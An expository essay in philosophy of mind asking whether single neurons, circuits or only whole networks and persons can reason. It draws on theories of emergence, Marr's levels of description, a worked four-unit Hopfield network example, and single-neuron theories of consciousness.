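# Whether single neurons or only whole networks can reason

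## The question and the terms it needs

A woman on her way to buy bread remembers that it is Sunday and that the baker is closed on Sundays. She concludes that the shop is shut and turns back. This is ordinary reasoning, in which she reached a conclusion from premises because they support it. Meanwhile, many of the roughly 86 billion nerve cells in her brain were exchanging signals, and it seems odd to say that any one of them worked out anything about a baker. What in her did the reasoning? It might be a single cell, a connected group of cells, the whole brain, or only the woman as a whole. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about this, and the dispute extends to artificial neural networks, which consist of very simple calculating elements yet produce what looks like reasoning.

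### Neurons, units and networks

A neuron (a nerve cell) receives signals from other neurons at contact points called synapses. Some signals excite the cell, pushing it towards firing, and others inhibit it. When excitation outweighs inhibition by enough within a short time, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down its output fibre, the axon, to its synapses with other cells. The pulse is all-or-nothing, so a stronger input typically makes a neuron fire more often, not more strongly. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, put the number of connections in a brain at about ten thousand times the number of cells.

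A threshold unit is an idealised neuron that keeps only this adding-up. It has inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each either 1 (active) or 0 (silent). Each input has a weight, a number that sets how much the input counts, and a negative weight does the work of an inhibitory synapse. The unit fires when the weighted sum exceeds a fixed threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

Suppose that x₁ is 1 on Sundays, x₂ is 1 when the shop closes on Sundays, both weights are 1, and θ is 1.5. The unit fires only when both inputs are 1, because the sum is then 2, while one active input gives a sum of only 1. So it fires exactly when the woman would be right to turn back. The unit would do the same sum if x₁ came from a smoke detector and x₂ from a thermometer, but its activity would then have to do with fire, so what a unit's activity is about depends at least partly on where its inputs come from.

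An artificial neural network consists of many units joined by directed links. Each link has a weight, and each unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of its inputs. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, say this basic idea has stayed the same since the field began. In most current networks, a unit passes on a graded number instead of a 1 or 0. The weights are learned rather than set by hand. As Rothschild (2026) explains in *The New Associationism*, a network starts with virtually no information about its task, and training repeatedly compares its outputs with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

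A language model is a network that has learned in this way to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The largest networks have trillions of weights, and developers routinely train language models on trillions of tokens. Most of these models use a design called the transformer. According to Millière's *Transformers* (2025), its central step is to score how relevant each element of a text is to the others and combine their information in proportion. Rothschild points out that the learning procedures have no known biological counterpart, so the likeness to brains is limited. But the puzzle about parts and wholes is the same for both, and "unit" can mean either a nerve cell or an element of an artificial network.

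### Two readings of "reasoning"

Reasoning is a process, whereas an argument is a set of propositions, one of them the conclusion, that can exist without anyone thinking it. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, calls inference "a movement of thought". Schechter, in *Deductive Reasoning*, likewise separates reasoning, a psychological process, from logic, the abstract theory of what follows from what.

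A definition of reasoning has to allow for mistakes, because people who depart from logic are often still reasoning. Schechter reports a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which 97% of subjects accepted inferences of the form "if it is Sunday, the shop is shut; it is Sunday; so the shop is shut". Given the same first premise, only 72% accepted the equally valid form "the shop is open, so it is not Sunday", and 63% accepted the invalid form "the shop is shut, so it is Sunday".

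On a modest definition, reasoning is a process that takes premises to conclusions they support, and does so across many cases. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith, whose view Boghossian discusses, sets a similar standard. A frog will suck up a rolling pellet of birdshot as if it were a fly, and will do the same with each pellet that follows. The piping plover is more flexible. It feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal that has proved harmless. The bird combines what it perceives with stored information, and Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird's inner states interact on the basis of their content.

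Boghossian objects that mere association can do as much. He imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, next thinks of all the suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but the man infers nothing. Requiring that the premises support the conclusion excludes this case, because his having fun is not evidence of suffering. Requiring that a system handle many cases excludes a sign that lights up "shut" every Sunday at one bakery, which would be right each time but useless for a chemist's that closes on Wednesdays. The threshold unit, with its four possible input patterns, is almost as limited. Griffiths and colleagues use the term productivity for the relevant capacity, which is the ability to handle structures that the system has never met before. There is no sharp cutoff for how many cases are enough, so on the modest reading, reasoning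 may well come in degrees.

On the demanding reading, the reasoner must also take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of this. Boghossian calls this the Taking Condition. He begins his case for it with responsibility, arguing that people are answerable for reasoning badly in a way that nobody is answerable for bad digestion. If the thought "shut" had merely appeared in the woman's head after the thought "Sunday", he would say, she would have nothing to answer for. By this standard he excludes machines, non-human animals and the unconscious processing of the visual system, but includes children. He grants that the looser notion may fit the cases he excludes, but claims that the stricter one matters to the theory of knowledge. Choosing between the two readings is therefore partly a choice of what to study.

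An obvious objection to the taking condition is that the woman never stopped to think that her premises supported anything. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, considers a similar case, in which someone recalls that it rained overnight and concludes that the streets are wet. He treats this inference as quick and almost automatic but still the person's own act, and in the later paper he holds that the taking is tacit. The condition may also lead to a regress. If moving from "these premises support it" to the conclusion is itself an inference, it needs a further taking, and so on. Boghossian answers with the example of a tennis player whose general intention to return balls on the left with a backhand guides each stroke, with no inference in between. Others would drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, leaves aside whether it is coherent and argues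 that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily take themselves to have by inference. Whether to keep the condition matters a good deal for the question about neurons, because it is much harder to see how a single cell could take one thing to support another than how it could pass some version of the modest test.

Neither reading mentions consciousness, meaning felt experience. A toothache is conscious but is not reasoning, and psychologists dispute whether reasoning can happen without consciousness. *Reasoning and Argumentation* (Mercier, 2025) describes two opposed views. In dual-process theories, reasoning is the slow, conscious system that corrects fast, unconscious intuitions. In the theory Mercier developed with Dan Sperber, reasoning is itself fast and largely unconscious, and its function is to find and evaluate reasons in exchanges with other people. An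 argument that a system feels nothing therefore doesn't settle whether it reasons, unless a further premise links reasoning to feeling. Several arguments about minds and their parts concern only feeling.

### Three questions in one

"Does a neuron reason?" combines three questions. The first is about which kinds of thing the word "reasons" properly applies to. Saying that a thing has a mental property, as in "the brain believes" or "the model reasons", is an ascription, and people make ascriptions freely. Boghossian lists examples of what people call inference, from working out a proof and a child's guess at hide-and-seek to what plovers, eyes and calculators do. The second question is about constitution, or what reasoning consists of when it takes place. The third is about explanation, or the level of description at which reasoning is best understood.

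Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone could consistently hold that only the woman reasons, that her reasoning consists entirely of cells firing, and that the best explanation of why she turned back mentions her beliefs about Sundays but no cells.

### Levels of description

A level of description is the vocabulary and degree of detail used to describe a system, for example in terms of cells, circuits or beliefs. The best-known scheme of levels in the study of the mind is Marr's, which grew out of his disappointment with single-cell recording. He had shared the 1960s hope that such recordings would explain vision, but by the early 1970s he doubted it. Even finding a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, would not explain why the brain has such a cell or how to build one out of simpler cells.

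Marr proposed that fully understanding an information-processing device requires three levels of description, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device does this, for instance by using ordinary numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. A child adding with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register, which runs it on transistors.

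The woman's inference has the same three levels. The top level is the task of working out from the day and a closing rule whether the shop is open, and the reason that is worth knowing. The middle level is how she carries out the task, and Schechter describes two rival theories of it. According to "mental logic", people apply rules to sentence-like representations. According to "mental models", they represent the possible situations and eliminate those that the premises rule out. The bottom level is the woman's neurons. Since each level leaves open how the level below carries it out, physically different systems might share one mental property, a possibility that philosophers call multiple realizability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on levels of analysis also records a criticism from philosophers who study mechanisms. They regard the levels as simplified views of a single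 integrated mechanism, not as independent layers of explanation.

Marr's levels do not correspond to sizes, since even the small threshold unit has all three: it computes whether two conditions both hold, it does so by adding and comparing, and its material may be a cell or a few transistors. Placing reasoning at the computational level therefore does not settle how large a thing must be to reason. That depends on how the properties of a whole relate to those of its parts.

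### Wholes and their parts

The loosest such relation is supervenience. Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones when any difference in the higher-level properties requires a difference in the lower-level ones. *Supervenience* (Bennett, 2025) gives the example of two tables, which cannot differ in solidity without some difference in their atoms. If reasoning supervenes on what the cells of a brain do, then an exact duplicate of the woman's brain, with the same cells and signals, would reason as hers does. The converse need not hold, because different brains can arrive at the same conclusion.

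The supervenience base may also be wider than one expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy is still a forgery, so being a genuine El Greco does not supervene on the paint alone. Bennett allows that some mental phenomena may likewise depend on more than the brain. Supervenience also explains nothing by itself. Bennett notes that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, simply because the sum cannot vary. People can agree that reasoning supervenes on the physical and still disagree about whether single neurons can reason.

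Reduction is the stronger claim that a higher-level property or theory is identical with, or fully explained by, a lower-level one. In Marr's example of a gas in a bottle, physicists describe temperature and pressure at their own level, without a separate equation for every particle, and show that this description agrees in principle with the one at the level of particles. Physicists also explain the temperature of a simple gas as the average energy of its molecules' motion, though a single molecule has no temperature. Similarly, a successful reduction of reasoning to the activity of cells would not mean that individual cells reason.

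The fallacy of composition is to wrongly infer that a whole has or lacks a property because its parts have or lack it, and the fallacy of division is the same error from whole to parts. Inferences between parts and wholes are sometimes sound. If a chair is white, its legs are white, but a heavy chair may have a light lining. *The fallacies of composition and division*, by van Eemeren and Grootendorst, proposes that a property carries over only if it is absolute and does not depend on how the parts fit together. "Heavy" is not absolute, because it involves a comparison with some standard. Shape depends on how the parts fit together, since four triangles can make a triangle or a rectangle. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but together they make table salt. A cabinet can be irresolute although every minister in it is resolute, because the ministers want different things.

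Reasoning seems to depend on how neurons are organized, since the woman's neurons, separated in a dish, would not work out when the baker opens. If so, it is a fallacy of composition to argue that the brain does not reason because no neuron does, and a fallacy of division to argue that neurons reason because the brain does. A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, so whether any neuron reasons has to be settled on other grounds.

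There are five competing answers. On the emergence view, only a suitably connected network reasons, and its reasoning is an emergent property, meaning that no part has it and that it depends on how the parts are organised. The emergence is weak if the property follows from the parts and their interactions, and strong if nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of these. Others locate thought in single neurons. The physiologist Horace Barlow came close to this in 1972 when he wrote, in a passage that Marr quotes, that "the activities of neurons, quite simply, are thought processes". The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker hold that only the whole animal reasons, and they call it a "mereological fallacy" to ascribe reasoning to its brain or its cells. A gradualist can agree that the animal reasons in the full sense and add that its parts do so to a lesser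 degree. Reductionists deny that anything new appears when units connect, and regard a network's reasoning as the activity of its units, described more briefly.

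## The emergence argument that only the network reasons

The argument for the emergence view has no single author, but its steps are these:

1. The brain reasons.
2. No neuron in the brain meets the conditions for reasoning.
3. The difference between a brain that reasons and neurons that do not lies in how the neurons connect.
4. So reasoning belongs to the organised whole, and to none of its neurons.

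Bennett and Hacker would reject the first premise, since they hold that the woman, not her brain, reasons. But they could replace "the brain" with "the woman", and the argument would still exclude the neurons.

The third premise excludes the older explanation that a living or thinking thing owes its powers to a special component. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) discussed the "entelechy", a non-material component that the biologist Hans Driesch thought all living bodies contained. Broad complained that nobody had ever isolated one, or passed one from a living man into a corpse to see whether the corpse revived. A soul that did the woman's reasoning for her would also be a special component. In the premise, "how the neurons connect" also has to include the signals that pass between them at the time, because a general anaesthetic stops a person reasoning while leaving the connections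 between her neurons in place.

### From chemistry to "More Is Different"

The argument descends from a nineteenth-century idea about chemistry. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways in which causes combine. When two forces push a body, their joint effect is the sum of the effects each would have alone. When two substances combine chemically, the product's properties are not the sum of the substances' properties. Mill thought living things were like the second case. In a passage that Kistler quotes in *The Material Mind*, he wrote that the laws of life would "never be deducible from the mere laws of the ingredients".

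Broad defined emergence for wholes whose parts A, B and C stand in a relation R, written R(A, B, C). A property is emergent if all wholes of that kind have it and nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of other kinds. Here, A, B and C would be neurons, R would be their pattern of connection, and the property would be reasoning.

Broad's main example was silver chloride. As far as anyone knew in 1925, a chemist could learn all about silver, chlorine and their other compounds and still have to examine a sample of silver chloride to find out how it behaves. Broad contrasted this with wholes he called mechanistic, such as a clock. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict what it will do from the arrangement of its springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics.

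Even a clock's behaviour does not follow from facts about its separate parts alone. Predicting what any whole will do also requires a law about how its parts act in combination. Broad gave the example of two taps filling a tank. Measuring the flow from each tap by itself does not show how much water the two deliver together, because they may share a pipe. People have learned the law for clocks from other things, but Broad thought the law for silver chloride might apply only to that compound.

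Chemistry turned out to be a poor place to look for such laws. Quantum mechanics arrived at about the time Broad was writing, and physicists used it to derive simple chemical facts from general principles. Kistler works through the simplest case, the hydrogen molecular ion, in which two protons share one electron. Physicists can calculate the system's energy at each distance between the protons from the three particles' electric charges, the electron's mass and the general equation of quantum mechanics. The ion holds together because this energy is lowest at one particular distance. Chemists can now also deduce several properties of silver chloride from laws that cover many compounds. Kistler concludes that what counts as emergent under Broad's criterion depends on the state of science at the time, because a property stops being emergent when somebody finds the more general law. If reasoning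 were emergent only in this way, the discovery of such a law might end its emergent status without any change in anybody's brain.

The physicist Philip Anderson kept the idea of new properties but dropped the claim that nobody could deduce them. In "More Is Different" (1972), he accepted that the same fundamental laws govern everything, but denied that scientists could therefore reconstruct the world from them. He argued that each level of complexity needs new concepts and generalisations, so psychology is not just applied biology. In a 1991 piece for the American Institute of Physics, he identified broken symmetry as the article's central idea. The forces between atoms favour no particular place or direction in space, yet the atoms of a crystal line up in rows that point in particular directions. A physicist who studied only two or three atoms would have little reason to think of the rigidity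 of crystals. Similarly, a reader might have a complete list of the signals in the woman's brain and still lack the concept of an inference.

### Water, ants and agents

The best-known comparison comes from the philosopher John Searle. Water is liquid, but no single molecule of it is wet, because liquidity consists in how the molecules move around one another. Searle argued that a brain can likewise be conscious or thirsty although none of its neurons is. He was mainly discussing conscious states, and reasoning may not have to be conscious, but the comparison extends to reasoning easily enough.

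Searle added that the neurons cause the mental state. Kistler objects that a cause and its effect are distinct events, as when a spider makes a web that can outlast it. By contrast, a metal conducts electricity only while its electrons behave in the relevant way. On this account, the joint activity of the woman's neurons determines that she is reasoning for as long as it lasts, rather than producing the reasoning as a separate, later event.

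Liquidity illustrates the third premise less well. A spoonful of water is as liquid as a lake, and it does not matter which molecules are next to each other. Neurons, however, form specific connections, and the argument depends on them.

An ant colony is a closer analogy. In a dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter describes an anteater who converses with a colony named Aunt Hillary. He draws trails in the ground, the ants change their routes in response, and he reads the new routes as replies. The individual ants understand none of this. Several levels separate them from the conversation. Ants form teams, teams form larger teams, and only the highest-level teams represent anything Aunt Hillary thinks about. The story helps readers imagine a thinking whole with unthinking parts, but it isn't evidence about the parts of real systems, because Hofstadter stipulated that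 the ants understand nothing.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, proposed that the mind is a large collection of "agents", each of which does something too simple to need a mind. In his example of a child building a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder switches on others that choose a place, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks switches on agents for finding a block, getting hold of it and putting it down. Builder itself only switches on other agents, but it can build towers together with all the agents under it.

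Minsky's agents are not neurons. Each might need thousands of them, and an agency such as the tower-builder is much smaller than a brain. So a circuit of moderate size inside the brain might reason even if no neuron does, and the numbered argument does not exclude this.

### Weak and strong emergence

Broad's definition is one version of strong emergence. Chalmers (2002) gives another in *Varieties of Emergence*, where a phenomenon is strongly emergent when the truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level. Broad allowed the person making the deduction to know only about the parts in isolation and in other wholes, whereas Chalmers allows every lower-level fact about the whole in question, including where each particle is at each moment. This makes it much harder for a phenomenon to meet Chalmers's test. For example, someone who knew the position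 of every atom could plausibly work out which molecules there are, even without knowing the laws of chemistry.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not deduce what it is like to see red. He also thinks it is coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours but without any experience.

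These considerations do not obviously apply to reasoning. Suppose an observer knew every signal in the woman's brain and how those signals relate to Sundays and shops. The observer could check whether the process leads from premises to conclusions the premises support, and whether it would do so in many other cases. On the modest reading, there would be nothing more to deduce. On the demanding reading, the observer would also have to establish that she took her premises to support her conclusion. If this taking is a tacit disposition, the observer should be able to deduce it from facts about the neurons and their surroundings. Chalmers's case for strong emergence would extend to reasoning only if taking involved felt experience.

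Weak emergence has no single definition either. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when the truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a more exact definition, under which a state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules that govern the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulation. Simulating a system means applying its rules repeatedly to see what happens.

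Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead, and a single rule fixes the next state of every cell:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive.
- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and produces "gliders", small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau admits that he can't prove there is no shortcut, and bases his claim on the fact that people have looked for one and found none.

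The same game gives the emergence argument some support. Groups of patterns that emit and absorb gliders can act as logic gates, and Conway proved that these gates can form a universal computer, which can carry out any computation. Each cell in it still responds only to the number of its live neighbours. Simple parts therefore don't limit what a whole can compute, and the argument's first two premises are at least consistent with each other.

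Bedau and Chalmers disagree about whether emergence depends on the observer. In an early note reprinted in his 2002 text, Chalmers calls emergence a psychological property because it depends on what someone finds interesting and hard to deduce. Bedau answers this sort of view in advance by arguing that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, so the need for simulation does not come from human limitations. Bedau's position is more useful for the question about neurons, because it would be strange if the woman's brain stopped being the thing that reasons once a neuroscientist understood it well enough not to be surprised by it.

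The emergence argument requires only weak emergence, and a looser form of it than Bedau's, because a formula that predicted the woman's conclusion from her wiring without a simulation would not make her neurons any better at reasoning. It is enough that no neuron reasons, that the reasoning depends on how the neurons are organised, and that it follows from what they do together. Strong emergence would make the argument harder to defend without strengthening it. Bedau calls one version, in which the emergent property acts on the parts with a power that does not come from them, "uncomfortably like magic".

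This loose notion of emergence applies to many things. Chalmers points out that if emergent properties were just properties that no part has, filing cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of them, and Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, makes the same complaint about definitions in terms of wholes and parts. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, thinks that even Bedau's definition needs a further condition, that the system's large-scale states be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list can capture them. For example, "She turned back because it was Sunday" is shorter than a record of several billion cells. But the numbered argument does not require emergence to be rare. It can treat reasoning as emergent in the same way as a filing cabinet's capacity to keep papers in order, though this leaves open whether calling reasoning emergent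 explains anything.

### Four tests for a mere sum

Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, offers a way to tell whether a property of a whole depends on how its parts are organised. He calls a property aggregative when the whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts with respect to that property, and he gives four conditions for this. The property must survive the exchange of parts. Adding or removing parts must change its amount but not its kind. Taking the whole apart and regrouping the parts must leave the property unchanged. The parts must not help or hinder one another in ways that affect it. Wimsatt counts a property as emergent if it fails any of these conditions.

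The weight of a brain passes all of them, whereas reasoning does not:

| Condition | Weight of the brain | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange parts | Two pieces of tissue trade places and the total is unchanged | If enough cells trade connections, signals from the eye end up where signals to the hand should go |
| Add or remove parts | There are more or fewer grams, but still grams | Some losses make no visible difference, while others end an ability |
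| Take apart and regroup | The pieces have the same total weight in any grouping | Separated pieces do not reason, however one groups them |
| No help or hindrance | Each cell adds its own weight, whatever its neighbours do | Excitation and inhibition between cells determine which of them fire |

Exchanging two similar neurons, or losing a few, would probably leave the woman's inference unchanged, so reasoning may come close to passing the first two tests when the changes are small. Wimsatt expects this, since many properties meet some of the conditions approximately, or only for some ways of dividing a system. He warns that people then forget these restrictions and treat the property as a simple sum. Of the examples he tabulates, only mass is fully aggregative. Even volume fails, since salt and water take up less space mixed than separate.

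Kistler doubts that the tests identify emergent properties quite correctly. A quartz crystal is transparent although its molecules are not, and it stays transparent when molecules change places or a few are removed, so a property can be emergent and still pass the first two tests. Wimsatt can accept this, because a property needs to fail only one test to count as emergent. Kistler also argues that interaction cannot be enough for emergence, since the stones in a heap attract one another by gravity and the heap's mass is still the sum of theirs. This objection seems to fail, because Wimsatt's fourth test concerns only interactions that affect the property in question, and the attraction between stones makes no measurable difference to the heap's mass.

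### A memory in four units

A small artificial network shows how a system can do something that none of its units does. The physicist John Hopfield described networks of this type in 1982, in a paper whose title includes the phrase "emergent collective computational abilities". The version used here has four units, each linked to the other three, and each unit has the value 1 or −1. As in a threshold unit, each unit's input is a weighted sum, in this case of the other units' values. The units update one at a time, taking the value 1 if the input is positive and −1 if it is negative.

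To store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), we set the weight between any two units to the product of their values. Units 1 and 2 have the same value, so the weight between them is 1 × 1 = 1. Units 3 and 4 also have the same value, so their weight is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The other four pairs have opposite values, so each gets a weight of −1.

Now start the network with the second unit wrong, in the state (1, −1, −1, −1). The input to unit 2 is

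(1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3

This is positive, so unit 2 flips from −1 to 1, which puts the network in the stored state. The other units don't change, because their inputs in the starting state were 1, −1 and −1, the same as their values. In the stored state, every unit's input is three times its value, so no more units flip.

Hopfield also gave such networks an "energy", a number that shows how badly the current state fits the weights. For each pair of units, multiply the weight by both values. Then add up the results and reverse the sign:

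E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, with each pair counted once

In the starting state, the three pairs that include unit 2 each contribute −1 and the other three each contribute 1, so the energy is 0. In the stored state, all six pairs contribute 1, and the energy is −6. A unit flips only when its input and its value have opposite signs, and each flip lowers the energy by twice the size of the input, here 2 × 3 = 6. The network has only sixteen possible states, so the energy can't keep falling forever, and the network always stops changing eventually.

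No single unit contains the pattern, since all four follow the same rule and each has only one value. The arrangement of the weights holds the memory. If the weight between units 1 and 3 is swapped with the weight between units 3 and 4, the network still has two weights of 1 and four of −1, but in the state (1, 1, −1, −1) unit 3 now has an input of 1 and flips, so the old memory is no longer stable. This illustrates the third premise on a very small scale, because the same units and the same collection of weights behave differently when the weights are rearranged. The memory therefore depends on organisation, but it would not count as weakly emergent on Bedau's strict definition, because anyone can predict all of this behaviour with a little arithmetic.

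The network recalls a stored pattern, which is not yet reasoning. Unit 1 stands for "it is Sunday", unit 2 for "the baker is shut", unit 3 for "it is raining" and unit 4 for "there is a queue". The network has stored one dry Sunday with the baker shut and no queue. It corrects "open" to "shut" by recalling that pattern, though it may look as if it has drawn the woman's conclusion. The reversed pattern, (−1, −1, 1, 1), also has an energy of −6 and is just as stable, though nobody stored it. After storing one dry Sunday, the network would therefore complete a rainy weekday just as readily. It would complete any other stored pattern in the same way, whether or not some of the pattern's items supported the rest, and it has no way to deal with a chemist's that closes on Wednesdays. A network's organisation must produce more than a stable memory before the network passes even the modest test for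 reasoning.

### Size, reduction and the second premise

The third premise concerns how units are arranged, so the argument doesn't support the idea, which Anderson's title might suggest, that a large enough number of units will reason. Four units with the right links recall a pattern, and a single exchange of weights is enough to spoil it. A million units without links would recall nothing. Finding out how many neurons a reasoning arrangement needs would take other kinds of evidence.

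The argument also does not show that reasoning is irreducible. Wimsatt gives the example of an electronic oscillator, in which a coil, a capacitor and a resistor, joined in a circuit with a voltage source, produce a regular oscillation that none of them produces alone. Engineers can calculate its frequency from the properties of the components. The oscillation is emergent because it depends on how the components are joined, and the components also fully explain it. If a neuroscientist one day explained every step of the woman's inference by the activity of her cells, that would confirm the third premise, not refute the argument.

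The second premise is the argument's most vulnerable point, because nothing else in the argument supports it. The dependence of reasoning on organisation does not support it either, as the example of a jury shows. A jury's verdict depends on who speaks to whom, in what order, and whether the rules require unanimity. Its deliberation is not a mere sum by Wimsatt's tests, yet each juror reasons. So even if a whole reasons only when its parts are suitably arranged, the parts may reason as well.

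The comparisons with molecules, ants and agents do not show that a single neuron cannot reason. Physicists know independently that a single molecule is not liquid, and Hofstadter and Minsky designed their ants and agents to be mindless, but whether a neuron reasons has to be investigated. The premise that it does not is safer on the demanding reading of "reason" than on the modest one, where it depends on how many different cases a single cell can handle. A living neuron, with thousands of synapses, may handle far more than a threshold unit with two inputs.

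## The case that single neurons think, decide or feel

The emergence argument relies on the premise that no neuron reasons. Several scientists and philosophers have made claims that seem to conflict with this premise: that the firing of one cell can stand for something as complex as a word, that one cell can have a complete conscious experience, and that neurons prefer and predict things in the same sense as people do. These claims are independent of one another, and none amounts to saying that a neuron reasons. But they make that conclusion more plausible, and the claim about experience comes with an argument that a network cannot have an experience at all.

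### One cell, one word

By 1972 physiologists had spent about two decades recording the pulses of single cells in animals' eyes and brains. Many of these cells responded only to something quite specific, such as a small dark spot moving across a frog's view or a bar of light at one angle. Barlow called this the cell's trigger feature. In "Single Units and Sensation", he proposed five principles:

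1. To understand how the nervous system works, scientists should study the interactions between cells, not anything larger or smaller.
2. Sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Development and experience match the trigger features of cells to patterns that recur in what the senses receive.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for.
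5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

Many readers took the fourth principle to imply that brains contain grandmother cells. The name comes from a story the physiologist Jerome Lettvin told his students around 1969, in which a surgeon removes every cell that responds to a patient's mother and then moves on to cells for grandmothers. The usual objection to such cells is that people recognise their grandmother in a green hat, in a red hat or asleep in a chair, and a brain with a separate cell for every such scene would run out of cells. Barlow's principle avoids this because each cell represents about as much of a scene as one word would, and cells can be combined as words can. With ten active at a time, a thousand of these cells can form about 2.6 × 10²³ different combinations, whereas a thousand cells that each stood for a whole scene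 could represent only a thousand scenes.

A harder objection is that one cell's firing rate is ambiguous. A cell that responds best to bright vertical bars may fire equally fast for a dim vertical bar and a bright tilted one, so a moderate rate need not mean moderate certainty. Several cells with different preferred angles can together distinguish the two bars, and information carried only by such joint activity is called a population code. Barlow could answer that a later cell, which receives input from all of these cells, compares their activity and fires less ambiguously. How far brains work this way is an empirical question, and recordings have since found cells in people that respond to one celebrity across many different photographs.

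Even if Barlow was right on all five points, that would not show that a single neuron thinks. A calendar page can stand for Sunday without working out anything from it. Barlow wrote that the activities of neurons, in the plural, are thought processes, and his first principle explains behaviour by the pattern of interactions between cells. An emergentist can accept that. Barlow disagrees more with Marr, because an account of how cells interact leaves out Marr's computational level.

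### Twelve men and a master cell

The argument that single cells have feelings, and do not just represent things, goes back to William James. In 1890 he asked his readers to imagine twelve men who each know one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together the men stand, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. James concluded that feelings do not add up to a larger feeling. Given a hundred feelings, one that belonged to the whole group would be a new, hundred-and-first feeling.

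This rests on the general principle that things combine only by having a joint effect on something else. Muscle fibres combine their strength because they all pull on one tendon. If they were detached from it, each could contract as hard as before, but they would have no combined effect. James also applied the principle to water, a favourite example of the emergentists. In his view, water is just hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, and its new properties are their joint effects on other things, such as our sense organs. By the same reasoning, a brain is just neurons in a certain arrangement unless their signals converge on something.

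James considered the theory that every brain cell has its own consciousness, and that a person's consciousness is that of one "pontifical" cell, which all the others influence. He saw two difficulties. Nobody had found a cell with such a central position, and a cell is no more a single thing than a brain is, since it consists of molecules, which consist of atoms. He thought a soul would more easily meet the logical requirement for a single thing, though he declined to base his psychology on one.

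### Many cells with the same experience

Around 2000, the biomedical scientist Jonathan Edwards and the physician Steven Sevush independently revived the theory, but with many master cells instead of one. In *The Case for Conscious Experience Being in Individual Neurons*, Edwards and Somov (2023) start from the fact that an experience contains many things at once. Someone who sees a red square beside a blue triangle also sees which colour goes with which shape, so signals about colour and shape have to combine somewhere. Following James, they hold that signals combine only if they act together on one thing.

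Each neuron sends pulses to about 10,000 others and receives pulses from about 10,000. Pulses from cells scattered across the brain have no joint effect until they reach a cell that receives them all. There they produce a pattern of electrical potentials along the dendrites, the branching fibres that carry a neuron's input synapses. According to Edwards and Somov, nothing larger than a cell receives many signals at once in this way, so experiences must occur in the dendrites of single cells. Because axons branch, many cells receive much the same signals. If the theory is right, thousands or even millions of cells in the woman's head may each have the experience of being on the way to the baker's.

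Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, argues that a pattern of activity spread over many cells cannot represent a scene, because a signal needs a receiver and nothing receives the whole pattern. Suppose that 73,456 cells out of a million at the back of the brain fire in response to a scene. Perhaps only 6,228 of those cells send branches to one group of cells further on, and 18,992 to another. A network also passes signals on in sequence, from A to B to C, whereas a group of cells would need to receive a pattern all at once to experience it together.

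Edwards and Somov suggest that a single cell could receive enough signals for an experience. They cite Barlow's estimate that an experience needs about 1,000 signals, and say that a pyramidal cell, the main type of large neuron in the cortex, can have up to 50,000 input channels. Edwards also applied the argument to machines in a lecture that Goldsmiths announced as *Why neither brains nor computers can be conscious, but cells might be* (2006). Brunel University London's *New theory of consciousness* presents a different view, that all living cells are conscious, including bacteria. Edwards thinks that the rich pattern of signals a neuron receives is what matters, not whether the neuron is alive.

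Sevush (2005), in *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness*, suggests which cells have the experiences people can put into words and how those cells could influence behaviour. He supposes that every neuron is conscious, most of them very simply, but attributes these experiences to large pyramidal cells in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain. This region receives signals from the senses, emotion and memory, and lies next to Broca's area, which produces grammatical speech. He proposes that similar patterns of signals arrive on the outer dendrites of many cells there, and that the pattern each cell receives is that cell's experience.

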